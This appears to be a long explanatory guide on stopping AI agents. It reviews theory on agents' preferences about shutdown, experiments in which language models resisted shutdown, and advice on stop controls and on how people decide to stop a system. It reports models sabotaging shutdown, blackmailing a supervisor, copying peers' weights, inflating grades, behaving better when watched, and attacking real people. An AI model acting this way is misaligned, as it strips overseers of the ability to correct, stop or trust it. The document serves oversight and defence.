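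### Preferences about how long to run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether an agent can be useful and still leave its shutdown button alone, and proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. Most of the theorem's six conditions seem like common sense, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. Another is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

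The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a short or long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. By this reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

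According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may give up today's 50 to avoid being shut down tomorrow. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice, but an agent with no patience is of little use.

Training an agent to dislike tampering would break one of the conditions, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still create a decoy, get another agent to interfere or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

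Thornley proposes dropping *completeness*, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often seem to violate it. Someone may have no preference between becoming a teacher and a nurse, and still have none after the teaching salary rises by $100. If they had been exactly indifferent, the raise would have made them prefer teaching.

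The proposed agent has preferences only between outcomes of equal length. In a one-hour run, the coding agent would prefer a correct migration to a faulty one. But it would have no preference between a one-hour run and a three-hour run, whatever it achieved in each. The hope is that such an agent would not give up anything to delay a shutdown.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the run longer. The training rewarded agents for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they had, and for not favouring any run length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

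Thorstad objects that this proposal makes agents less useful, a loss known as a *safety tax*. In one example, an agent can collect both available coins if it extends its run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to do that, while the proposed agent chooses between the two lengths at random. It would still choose at random if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad argues that a good agent should often prefer a longer run because it can do more good in that time.

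A defender of the proposal can reply that the loss arises only when the agent can change how long it runs, so a retailer that sets the length of each run loses nothing. The retailer may well want to make that decision itself. A greater worry for an operator is that an agent choosing at random will still delay its shutdown about half the time when the delay requires no sacrifice. Success in small grid worlds is also weak evidence of how an agent that can write software and create credentials would behave.

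### Obedience and human vigilance

A shutdown can fail because the system ignores the order or because nobody gives it. Carey and Everitt cover both cases in one definition. Their example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might open a new window after the user asks it to stop, or steer the conversation so that the user never asks.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. *Obedience* means that the agent, including any other agents it has created, shuts down whenever the human asks. *Vigilance* means that the human, given the available information, asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse on average, and the agent must not undermine this vigilance. This is essentially the threshold rule that the retailer's engineer used. *Caution* means that shutting the agent down would do no harm on balance. Without this condition, an agent could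 avoid a shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by becoming the only way to reach a hospital's records.

Together these conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Caution ensures that stopping does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping.

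Written reasons can help a human be vigilant. A human who always asked for a shutdown would be vigilant, but the agent would be useless. Carey and Everitt point out that better information about what the agent will do lets people be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

Carey and Everitt show that a system that works out for itself when to stop could do so at the right times and still disobey its user. For example, a chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, then stop at the right time by doing the opposite. If the user then came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would go on disobeying, whereas an obedient agent with a vigilant user would respond to the change.

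The guarantee is hard to apply because vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for people. If designers could specify that, they could build a system to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a way to stop it. The guarantee also requires people to be vigilant without fail, which no on-call engineer is. Carey and Everitt reply that existing methods may come close. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, and training could favour actions with small or reversible effects. They leave open whether this would be close enough to ensure safety.

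### From resistance to catastrophe

People who worry that AI could destroy humanity are often told that someone could just switch it off. They reply that AI systems may resist, and cite arguments like those above. Thorstad, writing in June 2026, doubts that these arguments are enough, because a system might resist shutdown in some situations and still accept it when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

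An agent may have many goals, and staying on can help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might stay on to pursue. Thorstad accepts that some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but none of the tasks in the most comprehensive study involved serious harm.

Thorstad's main objection to the First Theorem is that it describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, especially if people can say how worried they are. An agent that cares about the consequences might then conclude that continuing is worse than stopping. Thornley is right that agents may not always do what people want, but causing a catastrophe after an emphatic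 warning requires far more than occasional disobedience.

This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as proof that advanced AI would resist in a catastrophe. The objection does not show that a system will comply, because it depends on the agent believing the request and caring about the people who make it. An agent following instructions planted by an attacker might do neither. Most stop decisions also involve losses much smaller than a catastrophe. If the retailer's coding agent delayed a pause by 20 minutes, a real threat would cost another $2 million without endangering humanity.

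### What a defender can rely on

Shutting down a system should not depend on its cooperation. Each formal guarantee applies only to an agent with particular preferences or a particular way of learning, and an operator cannot check whether a deployed model meets those conditions. Thornley gives the game-playing system MuZero as an example of an agent whose preferences don't matter, because it has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them from doing so.

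An operator can bring a more capable agent closer to that position by keeping the means of stopping it out of its reach. The written rationale should cover whether the stop would still work if the agent opposed it, for example by restoring its own access.

Cooperation can still reduce the damage. A willing agent might list the keys it has created or explain how to resume the migration safely. The engineer can ask for this information after cutting off the agent's access, then check the answers before relying on them. If Thorstad is right, explaining the reason for the stop may make an agent more willing to accept it. But a hostile agent could also learn from the explanation what the defenders know, which is another reason to cut off its access first.

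Independent controls may not be enough against a much more capable system. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system could get round limits that seem solid to its makers, and they consider it unwise to build one that would resist if it could. Its developer would need independent controls and, before deployment, good evidence that the system will accept a shutdown.

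## Testing whether current models accept being switched off

Researchers can test how a language model responds to shutdown by giving it a task, announcing that its machine is about to be switched off, and counting how often it interferes. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the results of such tests on thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. The theories about goals and shutdown make such behaviour unsurprising, but they don't predict how often it happens or what reduces it.

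### An unfinished task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked each model to fetch and solve a list of maths problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. It could accept this and leave the task unfinished, or interfere. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer further problems.

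In Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with an explanation that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

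Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions for a whole session, than when it was in the *user prompt*, which contains the particular request. This is awkward for companies, which normally use the system prompt for rules that an agent should always follow. The 97% rate probably comes from a system-prompt condition, since it is well above the rates for the same kind of instruction in the user prompt.

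Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, and points out that the persistent resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair only for models told to allow a shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten, and a company could easily deploy a coding agent without mentioning shutdown in its prompts.

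### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

A model may resist shutdown simply because its instructions don't make clear whether finishing the task or accepting the shutdown comes first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by building an experiment similar to Palisade's and changing the instructions. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. A run in which the model looked around first and then complied counted as a failure. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions.

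| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning arrived | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown if a warning came | 84% |
| In advance, that shutdown had priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

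OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. In the runs where Gemini did not comply despite advance notice, it wrote in its reasoning about finishing the task or at least saving its progress. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. It regards the results as a sign of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intends harm.

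But the third version changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by no longer responding. Some of the earlier failures were therefore probably attempts to comply. The team also didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently in Palisade's experiment. The team accepts that resistance could return in a modified environment, and that the results don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

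One commenter on the post suggested instead that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, and obey only because it currently gives explicit instructions more weight. Users can forbid this behaviour in a prompt, but they can't list every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the investigators replied that the model only needed to infer that this shutdown would prevent it from finishing this task, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Both accounts fit the data, and the difference between them matters most when an agent meets a situation its instructions don't cover.

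Clearer wording also reduced resistance in Palisade's follow-up, but did not eliminate it. When Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they again worked less well than its own prompts. The two groups therefore agree that wording has a large effect, and differences in wording partly explain why their results differ. In *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Turner quotes Palisade's researchers as saying they still lack robust explanations for why models sometimes resist.

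An independent replication supports both groups' measurements. A participant in a one-week project run by the training organisation BlueDot used Palisade's published code to test o4-mini, with 100 runs in each condition. The model resisted in about 15% of runs under Palisade's original wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted under wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. However, zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true resistance rate of almost 3%, which would matter to a company that stops agents every day.

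Palisade also ran the experiment with a robot dog. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled the dog on patrol and could see through its camera. A person pressed a large red button that would shut the robot down at its next action. The model acted to prevent this in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it. These results show that resistance is not confined to maths problems on a command line.

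Wording also affected an earlier and better-known result. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that such behaviour came largely from prompts stressing the importance of achieving the goal, and that the risk fell to almost nothing without that language. The researchers added that companies almost never write such prompts, which is reassuring for ordinary use. But an operator should still check for such language, since a manager could add "do whatever it takes to finish tonight" to a migration request without thinking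 about shutdowns.

### Protecting another model

In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether one model would interfere with another's shutdown. They gave each model a job at a fictional company, such as grading another agent's work or clearing a server that held that agent's weights. Company documents showed that doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion, which nobody had asked the model to prevent.

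All seven models in the original study sometimes tried to protect another AI agent from being shut down. Some inflated the other agent's grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server, and some behaved better when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its records described good past cooperation with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refused the task and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the operator knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

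The conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 as an eighth model and reports the same pattern. The behaviour was stronger towards cooperative agents but also occurred towards uncooperative ones.

Critics questioned what the results mean. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who expected the result because models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought it more reasonable to say that "models are just doing weird things". Others suspected that the models had recognised they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, answered that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly*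 (2026) makes the same point. Potter's reply answers the complaint about the name, but not whether the behaviour would occur outside a staged scenario.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reproduced the behaviour in two harnesses that companies use, with real connections between servers. The weights file was still a fake, and in 16 runs the agents inspected it closely enough to find that it was almost entirely zeros. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

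*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, its results also differed from those it had published. The replicators suspect that the model's provider had changed something. If so, an operator's own test results can go out of date without warning.

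The replicators also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates did not differ significantly from those for an AI agent. A general reluctance to cause harm therefore fits the results better than loyalty among AI systems. Whatever the motive, the result is bad for a company that uses one model to monitor another, because the monitor may not report a fault if it expects the report to lead to a shutdown.

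The researchers measured inflated scores by comparing each model's grading with its grading when no document mentioned a shutdown. If knowing the consequence distorts the score, a company should take the simple precaution of asking its monitor to describe what an agent did without telling the monitor what will happen to the agent. A person or a fixed rule can then decide whether to stop the agent. Nobody appears to have tested this remedy, and a capable monitor might guess the consequence anyway.

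### When a model suspects a test

These experiments mostly cover models released in 2025 and early 2026, and none includes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. A company that uses a newer model should look for shutdown tests in the model's *system card*, the safety report its developer publishes with it. The company should read the results cautiously, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

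*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model may consider this and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise.

Anthropic's own audit tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test shaped its choices. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic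 says little about how the choices changed. A reader cannot tell whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or by how much.

If a model complies more often when it suspects a test, testers may need many more runs to find a failure. Suppose a model resists one shutdown in ten when it suspects nothing, and always complies when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 29 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would resist in only 0.4% of them, and the tester would need about 750 runs for the same chance. A hundred runs would show no failures about two times in three. This is a pessimistic case, and the 96% figure does not come from shutdown tests.

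Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave worse. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's reasoning sometimes included the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. This idea appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice and 89% of those with it. Failed tests might therefore overstate how often a model would resist a real operator.

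Failures still matter when a model thinks it is in a test, because a model that wrongly believes this can do real damage. During a security evaluation by UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

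Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A customer can't settle that question from a pass rate when the organisations with the closest access to these models disagree. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle it either. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

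### What an operator can do

The cheapest improvement is to write the stop instruction properly. In the experiments, "allow yourself to be shut down" often left models unsure what to do about their unfinished work. The retailer could tell its coding agent:

> If you receive a stop notice, make no further tool calls. This takes priority over the migration and every other instruction. Do not finish, save or tidy up your work first. Leaving the task incomplete is the correct result.

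This wording states the priority, what stopping involves and what happens to the task. Models obeyed less often when the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, so the retailer should test it there, in the task message and in both. It should also remove any instruction to finish the task no matter what.

The retailer then has to test the agent in the setup it will use, with the same model, harness, prompts and tools, but with dummy data and credentials. It should trigger the stop midway through a long job, because the models in Google DeepMind's experiment complied readily once they had finished. If the agent will work alongside other agents, the test should include them. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another agent was present and in 1% when it was alone, so testing it alone could have missed nearly all of the problem.

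The Berkeley group's follow-up also suggests varying the test by using real company names and leaving out prompts that encourage the agent to work without asking permission. If the results differ greatly between versions, the retailer should not rely on any of them. If the agent stops in all of 299 independent runs, the retailer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time *under those conditions*. The test needs repeating whenever the conditions change, and occasionally even if nothing seems to have changed.

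Even if a model gets a perfect score, the means of stopping the agent should stay out of its reach. In the maths and robot experiments, the model could reach the mechanism meant to shut it down, so the rates measure what models do when interference is possible. The retailer can instead have the cloud host revoke the agent's key through an administrator account that the agent cannot use. The agent should not be able to change the harness, the stop control or the monitor's settings, or to issue itself a new key. The engineer can test this without a model by giving the agent's permissions to an ordinary program that ignores every stop notice and checking whether the switch still stops it.

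## Presenting the case to the people who decide

Even if the engineer tests the switch and writes a sound rationale, the duty manager may make the wrong decision at 02:12. People accept what a machine recommends, ignore alarms that are usually false, delay stops that would be costly or embarrassing, and assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Experiments have measured how readily security analysts and programmers accept a machine's mistakes. There is less evidence on hesitation and shared responsibility.

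### Accepting what a machine recommends

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial of the company's own product. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts, randomly assigned to groups, sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked unaided, while another saw an AI agent's verdicts and could open a short justification for each. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible justifications.

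When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working unaided. The agent's mistakes had much less effect when it called a harmless email malicious. 54% of the analysts who saw that verdict accepted it, but 48% of the unaided analysts made the same error, and a gap that small could be chance.

The analysts had some reason to trust the agent's reassurances more than its warnings, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, against 80% of its "malicious" ones. Trusting the more accurate verdict makes sense on average, but the retailer could lose its database because of one wrong reassurance. Bono concludes that analysts need not review emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway. A company that uses an AI monitor to watch its agents could instead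 have someone examine a sample of the cleared cases without seeing the monitor's verdict.

People also miss faults when the machine gives no verdict. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug the automatic checks did not catch. Participants left 43 of 71 such bugs in place, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the bug. If the duty manager is sure the copy is fine, the engineer should ask what the manager has checked.

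### Ignoring frequent alarms

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, an effect called *alarm fatigue*. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated alert handling, gives the example of the US retailer Target, which suffered a major breach despite alerts from its security software. At the error rates used earlier, only about 1.5% of the monitor's flags would be real. An engineer who handled one flag a night would have an even chance of going more than six weeks without a real one.

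Requests for approval have a similar effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day from a safeguard with one who gets 500 and is approving by habit well before the end of the day. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not from tests on people.

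Past approvals are also weak evidence of safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a colleague at the retailer argues that agents create keys in most migrations, they should check whether anyone examined those keys or just clicked "allow".

Sending people fewer requests may not improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action individually let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for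 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. The retailer would have the same problem if every trigger led to the instruction "ask the duty manager".

### Hesitation and shared responsibility

Stopping an AI system needlessly is visible, and somebody has to answer for it, but if waiting causes harm, people may never connect that harm to the person who waited.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied 108 alerts that six analysts on a university's security team handled with an AI assistant. The assistant investigated each alert and drafted a report. In 34 cases, the analyst deleted the action it recommended and filed the report with no action. No analyst added an action or chose a stronger one. The analysts may well have been right. Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant found uncertain, for example, came from a kind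 of connection that the analysts knew students often set up.

Shared responsibility can delay a stop even when nobody is reluctant. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to report an emergency if they believe others have noticed it too. By 02:12 the engineer, the duty manager and the cloud host have all heard about the copy, and each could assume that another is about to act.

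Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be explicitly assigned to named people with training and specific tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person overseeing an AI system should not benefit from approving its output. The migration manager wants the copy to finish, so they should supply facts about it but not decide whether it continues.

### Whether explanations help

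Explanations often make people agree with a machine more without making them better at judging it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not change people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction more often, and a further analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones.

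Two other experiments found no gain in people's ability to reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations had no significant effect on reliance, and people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

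Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that an AI's explanations improved people's accuracy in one experiment but not in another. In the first, 80 students answered ten questions about written arguments from the US law school admission test. The AI's answer was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations helped them accept its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and correct its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). In the other experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles, and their scores rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

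The results most plausibly differ because readers could check some explanations and not others. A reader can compare a written argument with the question and notice a step that doesn't follow, but someone who reads why a student will probably fail can't verify the prediction. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues suggest that people struggled to turn words back into shapes, but their experiments also used different AI models, so they can't isolate the cause. Written explanations were not enough on their own, since those by human experts brought scores on the law school questions to only 55.5%.

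The form of the explanation may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. One was a short rationale that went from observation to reasoning to conclusion, much like an interpretive rationale.

| What people saw with the AI's verdict | Correct decisions | Average time |
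|---|---|---|
| A display of the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| A statement of what would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence display that opened into a rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The few extra seconds matter to someone clearing hundreds of alerts, but not to a manager deciding about one database. Although the study was small and Rajhans works for a company that sells security software, the study supports stating what would change the recommendation, as the engineer's page does.

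Readers also need the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking an AI's fact-checks overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. But few people open linked sources, so the engineer should paste the relevant log lines into the page.

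### When the system asks to stay on

A system may also influence the decision directly. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this with a small humanoid robot in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with the robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and added that it was scared.

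Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who switched it off, the plea raised the average hesitation from 4.7 to 10.0 seconds. The number of people who left the robot on did not differ significantly by whether it had earlier chatted warmly or kept to the task. People who heard the plea hesitated longest when the robot had kept to the task, perhaps because they did not expect a plea from it. A plea from a coding agent with no apparent personality might therefore affect an operator too.

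The students had no particular reason to switch the robot off, so an engineer watching customer data leave the company would probably be much less likely to give in. The students' motives also varied. Some felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, while others were curious or afraid of doing something wrong.

People who have used a system for months may be more reluctant to switch it off than people who met a robot ten minutes earlier. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that describing a language model as a companion changes what people believe about its mind. Such beliefs could make a plea more effective, but the paper does not show that attached users would refuse to switch a model off.

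*Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, an opinion piece, argues that people's ability to refuse an AI system after long interaction is an untested assumption. The point is reasonable, but its example, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is weak. The "shutdown mechanisms" in that dispute were a company's refusal, a presidential ban and a military order to change systems, and none of them involved an operator who hesitated to shut down a system because of attachment to it.

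A coding agent is more likely to give practical reasons than to plead. It might write that stopping now would corrupt the customer database, which could be true. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the most persuasive explanations made people slower without making them more accurate. At $100,000 a minute, a delay may be enough for a hostile agent. The duty manager should not debate the stop with the agent. The engineer can ask the database team about the risk of corruption and read the agent's arguments in full once it is isolated.

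### Who should write the rationale

At the university studied by Banstola and colleagues, text drafted by the AI assistant reached the final report in 91% of cases. If that assistant had been the system under suspicion, it would have written much of the case about itself. A closely related model would also be a poor choice of author, because in experiments models have inflated other models' grades to protect them. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

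The suspect system should contribute only its logs and, if useful, a clearly labelled statement. A model from another developer can gather evidence and prepare a draft, but a person should write the interpretation and the recommendation. Using another developer's model reduces the risk of favouritism but does not remove it, because some models also protected agents of other kinds.

Analysts distrusted the AI assistant's written summaries of what it had looked up, even correct ones, because they could not tell a real result from an invented one. The university team made the drafts easier to check by having the software attach a screenshot of each original page, which the text-only model could not have produced. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of later reports. Only three reports date from before the change, so its effect on the use of drafts is uncertain.

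Human editing can also introduce errors. In 26 reports, analysts deleted uncertainty that the assistant had expressed. They may have had good reason to, but in a rationale for stopping a system, the same edit would hide that uncertainty from the people deciding. Anyone who deletes a doubt should record what resolved it.

A second system can challenge the draft. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built an alert-handling system in which a separate judge weighs a proposed verdict against a challenge to it and can ask for more evidence. On 1,247 alerts, the system cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%, while passing 18.4% of alerts to human analysts. It also gathered evidence differently, so the challenge may not explain all of the improvement. The test supports looking for a rival explanation, but a tired duty manager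 might not use one as well as the system did.

### Laying out the decision page

The engineer's rationale could begin with a short summary that a manager can read on a phone:

> We need a decision by 02:14 on whether to revoke the coding agent's new key and pause the agent. We recommend doing both, because the agent is copying customer data to an account that nobody here can identify. The best reason not to is that this may be the migration approved on Monday, and stopping it would lose a night's work. We would change our recommendation if the cloud host or the migration team confirmed that the company owns the account and chose it for the migration. The duty manager decides or, if there is no answer by 02:13, the head of security does. If nobody has decided by 02:14, the engineer on call will revoke the key and pause the agent.

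Nobody should spend more than two minutes trying to reach a decider. This deadline comes from the earlier calculation that, at a 23% chance of real trouble, waiting that long costs more on average than isolating the agent at once. The last line makes stopping the agent the default, which works only if the retailer has already given the engineer the power to revoke keys.

If the recommendation comes first, people may read everything after it as confirmation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) instead shows analysts the evidence for and against each type of intrusion and recommends none. Research it cites suggests that delaying a recommendation makes people less likely to follow a machine's mistakes, but can also make experienced analysts reject good advice. For an isolation the retailer can reverse, speed probably matters more. For a shutdown, the person deciding could read the evidence and write down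 a provisional view before seeing the recommendation.

The support for these features varies, and none of the experiments involved a decision to stop a dangerous AI system.

| Feature | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | Experiments on AI advice, with mixed results | Plausible when time is short |
| Rival explanation beside it | Tsegai and colleagues' automated judge | Tested on machines; plausible for people |
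| What would change the recommendation | Rajhans' alert experiment | Tested in one small study |
| Deadline with a default | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | In use; benefit plausible |
| Named decider and deputy | Gaube and colleagues' framework | Plausible |
| Protection for a mistaken stop | The cost calculation for isolation | Plausible |
| Rehearsals with feedback | Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks | Tested indirectly |

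### Protecting and rehearsing the people who decide

Staff are likely to hesitate less if they know they will not be penalized for a mistaken stop made in good faith. When the chance of real trouble is 23%, isolating the agent is the right decision, even though 77 out of 100 such isolations will prove needless. A company that punished needless stops would therefore punish its engineers for most of their correct decisions. It should judge them on the evidence they had at the time, which the written page preserves, and judge decisions to let the agent run by the same standard.

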